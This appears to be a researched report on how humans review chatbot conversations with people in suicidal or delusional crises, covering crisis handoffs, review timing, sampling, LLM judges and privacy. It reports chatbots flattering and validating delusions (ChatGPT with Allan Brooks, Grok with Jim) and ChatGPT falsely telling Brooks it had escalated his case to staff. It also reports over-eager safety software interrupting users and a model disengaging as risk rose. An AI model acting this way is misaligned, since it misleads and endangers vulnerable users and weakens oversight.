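Better handoffs would also give crisis lines more work. 988 received about 7.4 million contacts in fiscal 2025, or 142,000 a week. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users worldwide show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, according to the estimate based on OpenAI's figures. If a fifth of them were in the United States and a quarter of those contacted 988, it would receive 60,000 contacts a week from ChatGPT users. Volume would rise by up to 42%, depending on how many of these people would have contacted 988 anyway. Officials in five of the 11 states and territories that GAO interviewed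 already had trouble recruiting and keeping staff. Without more counselors, longer waits would cancel part of the benefit of an easier handoff.

### Does a better handoff change what happens?

No published trial seems to have compared a warm handoff from a chatbot with a displayed number. The nearest evidence comes from Koko, a peer-support service. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski, Koko's Rob Morris and Matthew Nock reported a randomized trial in which software detected users who seemed to be in crisis. One group received the usual list of crisis services. The other also went through a short automated exchange about their reasons for not wanting to use one. The second group was 23% more likely to report having used a crisis service. The result relies on self-reports from users who answered the follow-up questions, but it supports the idea that a chatbot should discuss the number as well as display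 it.

The evidence for staying in touch afterwards is better, although most of it comes from hospitals. In a World Health Organization trial published in 2008, Alexandra Fleischmann and colleagues followed 1,867 people in five countries who had come to emergency departments after a suicide attempt. Half received only usual care. The rest also had an hour-long information session and then regular phone calls or visits over 18 months. By the end, 0.2% of the group with follow-up had died by suicide, compared with 2.2% of the others. Later trials of lighter contact, such as postcards and letters, have had mixed results.

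Madelyn Gould and colleagues interviewed 550 crisis line callers who had received follow-up calls. About 80% said the calls had helped stop them from killing themselves. The study had no comparison group, and people who disliked the calls may have been less willing to be interviewed.

These results may not hold for an automated "How are you feeling today?" from a chatbot, because part of the benefit may come from knowing that a particular person remembered to call. They still suggest that a company shouldn't treat a completed call as the end of the matter.

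Good data on what happens to people after they contact 988 would help settle this. *988's Vital Missing Piece*, a post by the crisis services company Behavioral Health Link, complains that states report how quickly centers answer but not whether callers are safer afterwards. The company has a commercial interest in follow-up care, but it is right that this information is missing.

The broadest evidence on outcomes covers the 988 line as a whole. PolicyLab's *Meeting Adolescents' Mental Health Needs Through 988 and Crisis Support* (2026) reports a study that found 4,400 fewer suicide deaths than projected among people aged 15 to 34 after 988's launch, a difference of 11%. The difference was 18% in the states that used 988 most. These results are encouraging, but other things also changed in those years, and the study could not show that 988 caused the difference.

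### What chatbots do when someone discloses

*Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 29 papers on how chatbots respond to people at risk. The chatbots were generally good at empathy and validation. They did not ask about risk unprompted, which is the first thing a 988 counselor must do. They often took several turns to mention a crisis line or professional help, and they did worst when the person's statements were ambiguous or the danger was moderate. None suggested unprompted that people make their surroundings safer, which is a standard part of a safety plan.

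Leading commercial models did better than open models and many companion apps. The review's search for papers ended in December 2025, so it includes little evidence about the models people use now, some of which react to warning signs earlier.

A referral can also fail because the number is for the wrong country. 988 works in the United States and Canada, but a user in Manila or Warsaw needs a different number. In a 2025 test of 29 chatbot apps, Pichowicz and colleagues found that the apps often failed to provide emergency contact information. A chatbot that doesn't know where someone is can ask, or link to an international directory. If it guesses, a person who has decided to call may find that the number doesn't work.

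Some systems give the right number but then engage less with the person. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play five invented clients in chats with an open model, OLMo-2-32b. Each new message revealed another risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt, and the participants rated every reply. As the risk factors accumulated, the model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking. Good clinical practice is to encourage more conversation as risk rises, because asking about suicide does not give people the idea and may reduce suicidal thoughts.

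Judd and colleagues warn that this withdrawal could make a person feel dismissed or abandoned. The fear is reasonable, but the experiment did not measure it, because therapists played the clients. The experiment also covered only one model, from 2025.

Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, blame this behavior on companies' fear of lawsuits. In their example, a teenager who speaks about distress for the first time gets a standard helpline message, feels rebuffed and becomes less willing to try again. They want chatbots to act more like teachers or clergy trained to notice a crisis. The chatbot would ask directly about the danger, stay with the person during the referral and help them prepare for the call, for instance by practicing it.

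*Seeking Late-Night Lifelines* (Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 American adults who had used a chatbot during a mental health crisis, often because they could not get professional help or feared burdening others. Most wanted as much help as possible, including referrals to outside services, and worried less about possible harm. Users therefore seem to object to a referral only when it replaces the conversation. The sample is small, though, and people whose chatbot made the crisis much worse may never have seen the survey.

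The longer a chatbot keeps someone talking, however, the more chances it has to say something harmful, and the easier it becomes for the person to put off calling a human. Kaveladze and colleagues accept that chatbots can encourage dependence and that they should tell users trained people are more reliable. Several of the researchers work or have worked for Microsoft, which sells a chatbot, and the group proposes legal protection for companies that follow its guidelines. Their advice about staying in the conversation is still sound as long as the chatbot keeps trying to hand the person over to a human.

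### Sending help without consent

Some people hesitate to call 988 because they fear the counselor will send the police. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 adults that Drapeau cites, 41% had this worry, and 40% worried about being forced to go to a hospital.

Under 988's policy, sending emergency services without consent is a last resort. The counselor must first try to calm the situation and agree with the person on something less invasive. If the person is at imminent risk and still can't or won't act to stay safe, or if a suicide attempt is already under way, the counselor must request help with or without consent.

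Drapeau, who works for Vibrant Emotional Health, the nonprofit that runs the network, collected figures from the centers that reported them between late 2019 and 2023:

- Counselors sent emergency services on 38,759 of 1,968,317 calls, or 2.0%.
- They judged the risk to be imminent in 66,209 calls, about 3.4% of the total.
- In 25.3% of those imminent-risk calls, the person agreed to emergency services.
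- In 24.8% (16,402 calls), counselors sent them without the person's agreement.

About 0.8% of all calls led to an involuntary dispatch, which should reassure someone who wants to talk about a bad week. But for a caller close to a suicide attempt, the chance was about one in four. A chatbot that tells such a person that 988 "almost never" sends the police would mislead them. It would be more honest to say that counselors try to agree on a plan first, but may send help without consent if they believe a life is in immediate danger.

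If 0.8% of the roughly five million calls 988 received in fiscal 2025 led to involuntary dispatches, that would be about 42,000 dispatches a year. This estimate is rough because only some centers reported data, and they did not all record it in the same way. CBS News quotes Drapeau acknowledging that the numbers "may not be perfect".

Crisis centers have also differed in how often they send emergency services. In a 2007 sample of calls to four centers, one sent them on 0.5% of calls and another on 8.5%. A difference that large suggests that a caller's chance of a police visit depended partly on which center answered, though some centers may have had more callers in acute danger.

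The main argument for these interventions is that people in a suicidal crisis are usually ambivalent about dying, so help that arrives in time may save someone who would later be glad of it. Vibrant Emotional Health's *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention that may involve police?* (2022) makes this case. Without a firm rule, counselors can also fail to send help during a suicide attempt. When Mishara and colleagues listened in on calls to an earlier national network in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 in which an attempt was in progress. Counselors sent emergency services in only six. In eight, the callers changed their minds, but in ten the counselors started no rescue. The current policy grew out of that finding.

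Critics object to both the coercion and the people who carry it out. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that 988 fails to provide safe, consensual and effective care, and calls for an end to interventions without consent. Vibrant rewrote the policy in December 2022 and dropped the term "active rescue", but the former crisis line director Jess Stohlmann-Rainey told Mad in America that the new policy was "not that different" in practice. Vibrant concedes the "questionable efficacy" of a police response to suicide risk.

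The two sides disagree least about someone whose attempt is already under way, since that person may need an ambulance within minutes. The harder case is someone who intends to act soon and refuses every suggestion but has not yet done anything. Sending the police might save that person, or it might frighten them and stop them from ever telling anyone again. Counts of dispatches don't measure how often each happens.

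Mobile crisis teams avoid part of the problem by sending mental health workers. Since March 2026, 988 counselors in North Carolina have been able to send a team in real time, according to ABC11's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline marks 4 years* (2026). In the state that NRI describes, mobile crisis teams resolved 72% of the crises they attended without more intensive services. But they do not exist everywhere, and a visit made without the person's consent is still unwanted.

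A chatbot company faces this dispute as soon as one of its reviewers calls 988 about a user. Crisis lines call such a reviewer a third party, meaning someone worried about another person. The counselor will ask for the user's contact details and try to speak to the user directly, perhaps in a three-way call. If that fails, the counselor has to judge the danger secondhand and can't calm the user down. In a study of third-party calls at eight centers, Gould and colleagues found that emergency services became involved in 58.1% of those with imminent risk. In their earlier study, counselors sent emergency services in about 44% of imminent-risk calls. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different years and centers, but one would expect the rate to be higher for third-party calls.

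The one welfare check in Sona's study also began with a call from a third party. A company that wants to avoid such visits should try to bring the user into the call, for example by telling them in the chat that a counselor is on the line and would like to talk.

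## Reviewing replies after they have been sent

A reviewer who reads a conversation after it has ended keeps nobody waiting and can read the whole exchange. But the user has already seen every reply, so the reviewer's options depend on how soon the review happens. Within a few minutes, the reviewer may still be able to correct bad advice before the user acts on it. After a month, the reviewer can usually only help the company improve the system for other users.

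### Checking every conversation within minutes

In the clinic study of AMIE, Google's medical chatbot, the physician who had watched the chat spoke to the patient on the same video call as soon as the chat ended, and corrected any errors or made-up facts. Brodeur and colleagues also sent the transcript to the clinician who saw the patient up to five days later, since that clinician might notice something the first physician had missed.

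*Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée et al., 2024) describes three weeks in which Mo, a chatbot from the French health insurer Alan, answered some of the patients who used Alan's medical advice chat. Mo's replies went straight to the patient, and a physician rated the conversation within 15 minutes. Physicians rated 95% of Mo's 298 conversations as good or excellent, which leaves about 15 that were not. A patient asking about a rash can usually wait 15 minutes for a correction, but someone in a suicidal crisis may not have that long.

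Researchers at Dartmouth College reviewed messages from Therabot, a chatbot for people with mental health problems. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 American adults with depression, generalized anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list. Among participants with depression, average scores on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which run from 0 to 27, fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more with Therabot.

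In the Therabot trial, staff read the chatbot's messages after it had sent them. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Acting on a danger that was still present counts as live escalation, even when staff found it by reading sent messages. The trial therefore tested a chatbot supervised by staff, and its good results may not carry over to an unsupervised one. At the trial's rate of intervention, a service with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions every four weeks.

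### Reading a selection: Grow Therapy

Grow Therapy's coaching chatbot held 352,649 conversations in ten months, too many for its clinicians to read. Scult and colleagues report that a language model scores every conversation on qualities such as empathy, safety, clinical appropriateness and effectiveness, and licensed psychologists and social workers then read a subset. They first read conversations in which the safety software raised a concern. They also read a larger share of those with low scores or unusual length, and a random sample of conversations the scorer did not flag.

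Clinicians judged a conversation to be of lower quality about four times as often when the scorer had flagged it as when it had not. Scult and colleagues conclude that the flagged conversations capture "a substantial proportion" of the problems. Whether they do depends on a number the paper does not give, which is how many conversations the scorer flags. If it flags a share *f* of them, the flagged group contains this share of all the poor conversations:

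4*f* ÷ (4*f* + 1 − *f*)

| Share of conversations flagged | Share of poor conversations that are in the flagged group |
|---|---|
| 5% | 17% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 40% | 73% |

If the scorer flagged one conversation in ten, more than two-thirds of the poor ones would be among the unflagged conversations, which clinicians sample only lightly. The fourfold figure also doesn't show how common poor conversations are. They could make up 40% of flagged conversations and 10% of the others, or 4% and 1%.

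The clinicians' reading led to at least two changes. The safety software had been interrupting some clients who described panic-like symptoms and showing them a list of crisis resources they did not need. The team adjusted the software's thresholds, which reduced these interruptions. According to Scult and colleagues, the software detected genuine concerns as well as before.

The coach also agreed too readily with clients about their quarrels. In one of the company's mock test conversations, a client complains about a friend with bipolar disorder who snaps at them. The coach calls the friendship unhealthy, suggests keeping a distance and finally tells the client that "protecting yourself is the right call here". No single reply would trigger a self-harm detector, but the coach never asks how the friend might see things. The reviewers found that in real conversations this agreement built up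 over many turns, because the coach retained so much of what the client had said that it adopted the client's view. After the team shortened the coach's memory, its scores for resisting this kind of flattery improved.

That repair reduces what the coach remembers, so the coach could also forget an earlier warning sign, which is the problem OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to solve. Grow Therapy's safety software is a separate model, so it may still have the relevant context.

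Scult and colleagues do not say how much either change helped, and three of the five work for the company. They report that clients sounded more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations, according to the automated scorer. But a coach that took the client's side in every quarrel might also do well on that measure. The company needed people to read the transcripts to discover that agreement had become a problem.

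### How many conversations to read

A random sample can reveal problems that the software was never set up to flag, and it shows how common they are. Its weakness is rare failures. Suppose a failure occurs in a share *p* of conversations. The chance that one randomly chosen conversation is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of *n* conversations are free of it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is therefore:

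1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a reviewer who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.9999^1,000). Dividing three by the failure rate gives the approximate number of conversations needed for a 95% chance, which here is 30,000.

| How often the failure occurs | Conversations needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Reading time at five minutes each |
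|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

At Grow Therapy, a one-in-10,000 failure would have occurred about 35 times in the ten months. A clinician who read 1,000 random conversations would probably have seen none of these failures.

Companies need to review more conversations than the table suggests. A reviewer who sees a failure once may take it for a fluke, and a 95% chance of seeing it three times requires about 63,000 conversations. The formula also assumes that reviewers recognize every failure. If they overlook half of them, which is plausible because attention declines when errors are rare, the sample has to be twice as large. The company also has to start again with a new sample after each update, because a sample describes only the version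 of the chatbot that produced it.

Flags can reduce how much a reviewer has to read. If a failure occurs in one unflagged conversation in 10,000 but is four times as common among flagged ones, a reviewer needs to read only about 7,500 flagged conversations for the same 95% chance of finding the failure. But failures the scorer doesn't detect won't be more common among flagged conversations, so a company needs to sample both flagged and unflagged ones.

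### Can a model read in the clinician's place?

A company that cannot hire enough people to review its chatbot's conversations can have a language model read them all. OpenAI describes on its alignment blog how AI judges review millions of ChatGPT conversations in several languages. For each problem, the judge explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. Users seemed not to have noticed some of the problems, so complaints would not have revealed them.

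In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues studied how far such a judge can replace a clinician. They tested VERA-MH, an open-source method for scoring how chatbots treat people at risk of suicide. The scores cover whether the chatbot detects possible risk, asks about it directly, guides the person to human care, holds a supportive conversation and respects the limits of what an AI should do. The possible ratings on each point are best practice, flawed but unlikely to do harm, high potential for harm, and "not relevant", which is for conversations without any sign of risk.

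The researchers generated 90 conversations in which one language model played a distressed user and another answered as the chatbot. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each conversation independently. Four language models then rated the same conversations using the same instructions.

The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

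alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Pairs of clinicians gave different ratings about 17% of the time. Randomly shuffled ratings would have differed about 72% of the time, so the clinicians' alpha was 0.77.

GPT-4o, as the judge, scored 0.81 for agreement with the clinicians' majority verdict. A majority verdict smooths out individual lapses, so it is easier to agree with than a single clinician's, and the score does not show that the model was more reliable than the clinicians. When Bentley and colleagues treated GPT-4o as one more rater alongside the clinicians, the alpha was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

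The results on serious errors are less reassuring. A majority of the clinicians found a high potential for harm in 106 ratings. The models identified 82 to 90 of these (77% to 85%), so a company that relied on one of these models would miss roughly one serious problem in five.

False alarms would also be a problem in ordinary use. GPT-4o found a high potential for harm in about 6% of the cases where a clinician saw best practice or a minor flaw. If one real conversation in 1,000 contained a harmful reply, and a judge caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 6% of the rest, only about one flag in 76 would be correct. The real figure may be better, because most conversations are about subjects such as recipes and homework, which are harder to mistake for a dangerous exchange about suicide.

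One advantage of a model is that it can check every transcript for omissions, which a tired human reader could easily overlook. In over half of their ratings of whether the chatbot asked about risk, the clinicians marked it down for not clarifying whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. GPT-4o found the same omission in half of the conversations.

The clinicians disagreed on a quarter of the ratings. The most common split between two of them was between best practice and a high potential for harm. A company therefore can't settle every difficult case by passing it from the model to one clinician.

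These results come only from simulated conversations of at most 20 turns, and the clinicians found the simulated users' writing only "somewhat realistic". The study was about suicide risk, so it does not show whether a model would detect a delusion that develops over several weeks. The researchers work for Spring Health, which has developed its own chatbot, but they warn against using VERA-MH as a certificate of safety or a replacement for human oversight. On this evidence, a model is good enough to choose what clinicians read first, but companies shouldn't assume that everything it passes is safe.

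### A review finds what it looks for

OpenAI's early investigators were not looking for users in distress. One of the first signs of trouble was a wave of puzzling emails that Sam Altman and other company leaders received in March 2025, according to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The senders felt that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

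The following month's update made ChatGPT even more agreeable. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation first published by The Observer, reports that after the update's release on April 25, users shared absurd examples of the chatbot's praise online. When one user said they had stopped taking their medication and left their family, it congratulated them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and acknowledged that the model had been validating doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. This was a fast correction for post-hoc review, but hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT that spring, and those who received such replies had read them before OpenAI withdrew the update.

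Checking conversations for signs of distress may not be enough to catch delusions. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, argues that safeguards such as helpline messages are designed for acute crises, while delusions tend to grow in long conversations where the chatbot keeps confirming the user's distorted ideas.

Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in England, had a similar experience with Grok, xAI's chatbot. He began with practical questions about making money from home and moved on to God and quantum mechanics. Grok agreed with what he said and built on it. Jim stopped sleeping, came to believe that the chatbot was alive, and was in a psychiatric hospital by April 2025. A search for suicidal language would have missed conversations like these.

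In a case like Jim's, a review has to follow the person across conversations. Jim told Grok from the hospital that he had been detained and asked what he could do, a message a reviewer could hardly have missed. But he then opened a new chat and asked strange, abstract questions, which Grok answered enthusiastically. Anyone who reviewed only the second chat would have had much less reason to worry. It took months for anybody to connect his illness with the chatbot, and his doctors had let him keep his devices.

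One study suggests that software could recognize such cases if it saw enough of the conversation. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five chatbots with a simulated user who became increasingly delusional. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 grew safer as the conversation went on, and Nicholls found that more context helped them recognize a user in crisis. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently went along with the delusions. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 would presumably make better reviewers, although Nicholls tested them as chatbots, not as reviewers.

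Outsiders cannot tell how well OpenAI detects delusions among its users. The company has estimated how many users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it has not published its definition of AI-associated delusions or its method for detecting them. A member of its expert council on well-being told The Observer that the council did not know how the company had made the estimate.

### The Brooks transcripts

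Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, obtained the transcripts of Allan Brooks's May 2025 conversations with ChatGPT, with Brooks's permission, and analyzed them afterwards. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how ChatGPT built up Brooks's belief that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. Brooks had no history of mental illness, but he spent about three weeks in a paranoid spiral before another chatbot, Google's Gemini, helped him break free (Fortune, 2025).

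The transcripts run to more than a million words. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need about 67 hours to read them, so no company could review many such cases without software to find the important passages.

OpenAI already had safety classifiers that could have helped. When Adler applied them to the transcripts, they flagged more than 85% of a sample of 200 ChatGPT messages for unwavering agreement with Brooks and more than 90% for praising his uniqueness. Such classifiers can make mistakes, and many harmless chats would contain some flattery, but rates this high over several weeks would have been a good reason for a person to review the conversation.

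When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks was doubtful and asked whether this was true. ChatGPT insisted it was, and added that his distress had automatically triggered a critical moderation flag. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not file such a report.

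The false promise was dangerous because a person who believes that staff are already reading the conversation has less reason to contact anyone else. Someone in a suicidal crisis might wait for a call that nobody is going to make. A chatbot should say plainly that it can't alert staff, unless it can, and show the user how to make a report.

A report form is only useful if somebody responds. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested OpenAI's form for users in the European Union. Its researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content about self-harm, suicide and eating disorders. According to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the company responded to only one report. OpenAI may have read some of the others without replying, but a child who sent them could not have known.

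User reports miss people who don't realize anything is wrong, like Brooks for most of those three weeks. But once a company knows of one such case, it can search for others. Adler recommends software that looks for conversations with a similar meaning, even if they use different words. Reading Brooks's transcripts could help staff find other users while their delusions are still developing.

### When the reader arrives too late

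Flagging a conversation does little good if nobody has time to read it. The Pulitzer Center's article describes a small OpenAI team with this problem. It introduces Sarah, who used to feel as if she read people's diaries for a living.

A review team that falls a little short each day soon has a long backlog. Suppose software flags 1,000 conversations a day and the staff can read 800. After 30 days, 6,000 are waiting. If the staff read them in order, a newly flagged conversation will wait seven and a half days, and the delay will keep growing. The staff could read the most alarming conversations first, as Crisis Text Line does with its queue, but they would never reach some of the others. To stop the backlog from growing, the company has to hire more readers or flag fewer conversations.

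Reviewers who read a chat soon after it is sent may still not act on what they find. Months before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI had banned the suspect's account without telling the police. Many of the people who read chats also have a task other than looking for users in danger. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that humans read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

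Random sampling is slower still. If a chatbot holds a million conversations a week and one in 10,000 contains a particular dangerous reply, about 100 people receive it each week. A team that reads 1,000 random conversations a week will take ten weeks, on average, to find the first example. By then about 1,000 people will have received the reply, and the company will still have to fix the fault. It could also search its records for the other recipients and write to them, as the AMIE physicians corrected errors with each patient. Scult and colleagues describe changes to Grow Therapy's system but don't mention contacting clients whom the coach had already encouraged in a quarrel.

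The delay is longest when people read the conversations only after a death. Luca Cella Walker, a 16-year-old from Hampshire, England, asked ChatGPT for advice about suicide before he died in May 2025. His inquest took place in March 2026, ten months later. By April 2026, The Observer had counted 26 or more lawsuits and other reported cases in which people blamed a chatbot from OpenAI, Google or Character.AI for a death or for severe damage to someone's mental health.

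An inquiry can reveal things that an automated detector would probably miss. Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI over his death, told ChatGPT that it was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. According to court records cited by PolitiFact, ChatGPT answered that his brother knew only the side Adam chose to show him, but that it had seen Adam's darkest thoughts and was still his friend. This part of the answer does not mention suicide, but a clinician would probably notice that the chatbot was presenting itself as closer to a troubled teenager than his family was.

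Transcripts that emerge through a lawsuit are also imperfect evidence because each side chooses what to quote. OpenAI argues that the Raine complaint used selected passages that need more context. Readers who know how a conversation ended may also see warnings in remarks that would have seemed ordinary at the time.

Laura Reiley, a journalist whose daughter Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025, has urged OpenAI to let researchers study the conversations of users who have died (Giacomazzo, *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role*). Reiley discovered after Sophie's death that she had discussed her worsening suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT and that it had helped edit the note she left. Altman has acknowledged that experts are still unsure how chatbots should best handle these crises, and such a study could help them find out.

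To learn which replies make a difference, researchers would also need conversations with people who were in similar danger and survived. Without them, a kind of reply that appeared in most of the conversations before a death might look like a cause, even if it was just as common in the survivors' conversations.

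## What each timing costs in privacy and willingness to confide

A woman who tells a chatbot that she wants to die may never have told anyone before. If a human is to check the conversation, she loses some of her privacy, and the loss has four parts:

1. A stranger reads what she wrote.
2. The company keeps a record, which a court, a hacker or a relative might see later.
3. Somebody outside the company, such as a parent or the police, learns about her.
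4. She writes less than she otherwise would, because she knows or suspects that this can happen.

Her silence is a cost to safety as well as to privacy, since a reviewer can respond only to what people write.

| | Pre-approval | Live escalation | Post-hoc review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger reads | Every conversation | Conversations that set off an alert | Conversations that software or chance selects |
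| The company keeps a record | At least until the reviewer releases the reply | Until somebody has followed up the alert | For weeks or months |
| An outsider finds out | Only if the reviewer can also raise an alarm | Often, because this is how help arrives | Rarely, and usually late |
| The person says less | Probably the most, if the service is open about it | Mainly people who fear what an alert leads to | Little, until users learn about the review |

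The bottom row is a judgment, because no published study seems to have compared the timings on it.

### How many conversations a human reads

Suppose that 0.15% of a million conversations involve a person at risk, the same rough assumption as before, and that the alerts come from a detector as accurate as Sona's was in testing.

| | Conversations a human reads | People at risk among them | Conversations read per person at risk |
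|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-approval | 1,000,000 | 1,500 | 667 |
| Live escalation | About 8,000 | 1,500 | 5 |
| Post-hoc review of a random 1% | 10,000 | 15 | 667 |

The random sample exposes fewer people than pre-approval overall, but just as many other people for each person at risk, because neither method selects conversations by their content. Of the 10,000 people in the sample, 9,985 gave no sign of risk. Alerts expose far fewer other people for each person at risk, even though about four in five alerts are false.

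Alert software will probably select a conversation in which someone writes about suicide, whereas a 1% sample will probably miss it. Live escalation therefore exposes few people, but at their worst moments. The risk from sampling grows with use. At a 1% rate, someone who has 200 conversations in a year has an 87% chance that a reviewer reads at least one (1 − 0.99^200).

A reviewer who checks a conversation for suicidal thoughts may also learn about other private matters, such as substance use. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) analyzed chat histories that users of companion chatbots had donated. Among the conversations in which people revealed most about themselves, 60.8% involved emotional distress, 18.0% suicidal thoughts and 17.5% substance use.

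### Readers with another purpose

Companies also let people read chats for reasons unrelated to the user's safety. In September 2026 Cox reported for the technology site 404 Media that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, which can include whole conversations, and rate the replies. Leaked documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less, so some of this work could make it safer, but it doesn't help the person whose chat the contractor is reading.

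The contractors do not see usernames. OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, but acknowledges that sensitive details can get through. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that contractors can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes shows what the person has used it for and where they may live. OpenAI also warns that its redaction software, Privacy Filter, can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

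404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users that humans may read their chats. The company did not answer, and pointed to a help page only after the article came out. Someone who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users probably don't know humans may read them. Anthropic says it also uses human reviewers, for users who turn on the setting that allows it, and Google's Gemini has a notice that humans review some saved chats.

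Crisis Text Line, a nonprofit volunteer texting service, also lost trust in January 2022, when Politico reported that it had shared data from its conversations with Loris, a for-profit company it had founded, which used the data to develop customer-service software. The service said that it had anonymized the data and that texters had agreed to its terms of service. After several days of criticism, it stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

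The criticism would hold even if no one had identified a texter. People had written to the service because they were desperate, and few would have expected their messages to help companies deal with customers. Anonymizing a conversation protects the writer's identity, but the writer may still object to some uses of it. A chatbot company that says it reads chats to keep people safe should therefore ask users separately before using those chats to improve its product.

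### Does oversight silence the people it is meant to help?

The most serious objection to oversight is that it deters the disclosures it depends on. The argument has five premises:

1. A reviewer can respond only to danger that a person reveals.
2. People find out that humans may read their chats and act on them.
3. Many people in danger fear what would happen next, such as a police visit or a forced hospital stay.
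4. Because of this fear, they hide their suicidal thoughts or move to a chatbot that nobody checks.
5. This leaves them worse off than if they had confided in a chatbot without oversight.

Reviewers depend on what users reveal. If Cox's source is right, many users don't know about the reviewers, so oversight may deter few of them from confiding now and many more after a scandal. A company can't ethically solve this by keeping users ignorant.

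Therapy studies provide good evidence that people fear the consequences of disclosure. *It is never okay to talk about suicide* (2018) draws on short written explanations from 66 therapy clients of why they had hidden suicidal thoughts from their therapists. Seventy percent feared practical consequences outside therapy, above all involuntary hospitalization, which they thought could follow even from mild suicidal thoughts. Shame mattered less. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if the threat of hospitalization were reduced or controlled. Because all 66 had hidden suicidal thoughts, the study does not show how common concealment is. Blanchard adds in a related dissertation that the sample had too few men and minority clients.

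The fear also affects people in acute danger. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* describes interviews with patients in Washington State who had reported no suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 questionnaire and attempted suicide within 60 days. One reason they gave for not reporting such thoughts was fear of what would happen if they did, according to Psychiatric News' *Study Examines Why Patients May Not Discuss Suicidal Thoughts During Doctor Visits* (2018).

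Young people have similar worries about confidentiality. Life in Mind's summary of *Non-disclosing youth* describes a survey of 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts and seen a mental health professional. Of these, 39% had never told the professional about the thoughts. The full paper reports that 133 respondents gave concern about confidentiality as a reason. That is 26% of the whole sample, or about two-thirds of those who never disclosed, assuming nobody else answered the question.

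Other research suggests that fear of intervention is only part of the explanation. Peterkin, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Rates and Reasons for Concealing Suicidal Ideation From Clinicians*, surveyed 6,770 adults in 12 countries who had ever had suicidal thoughts. The share who had hidden them from a clinician ranged from 7.2% in Taiwan to 48.2% in the United States. The most common type of reason, given by 35.6% of those who had hidden them, was "negative internal experiences", which a promise not to call the police would not remove.

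People who hold back from crisis lines have similarly mixed motives. Some cannot tell what would lead to a police visit, and one hotline user told Mad in America that staff had not explained how they make that decision. But *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* analyzed answers from 1,083 people with severe suicidal thoughts who were unlikely to contact a helpline, and the most common reason, mentioned 259 times, was that talking to a counselor would not help. Fear of the conversation itself came second, with 151 mentions.

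Trans Lifeline's *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* describes a crisis line that tries to remove callers' fear of unwanted intervention. Its operators do not call emergency services for a caller in danger unless the caller asks. Trans Lifeline says callers report trusting the service because of this policy. That is plausible, but the organization has not compared its callers with similar people who were offered an ordinary line.

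### What happens when people think a human is watching

The best test would tell some suicidal chatbot users, chosen at random, that a human may read their messages, and then compare what each group reveals. No published experiment seems to have done this. The nearest is *It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014), a study of adults who talked about their health to an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and told the others that a colleague in another room controlled it and could see and hear them. In each group, a human actually controlled the interviewer for some participants and software controlled it for the rest.

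Participants who believed they were talking to a computer said they were less afraid of revealing things about themselves and tried less hard to make a good impression. Who was actually in control made no difference to either measure. MD+DI reports that one participant later said of the observers, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there".

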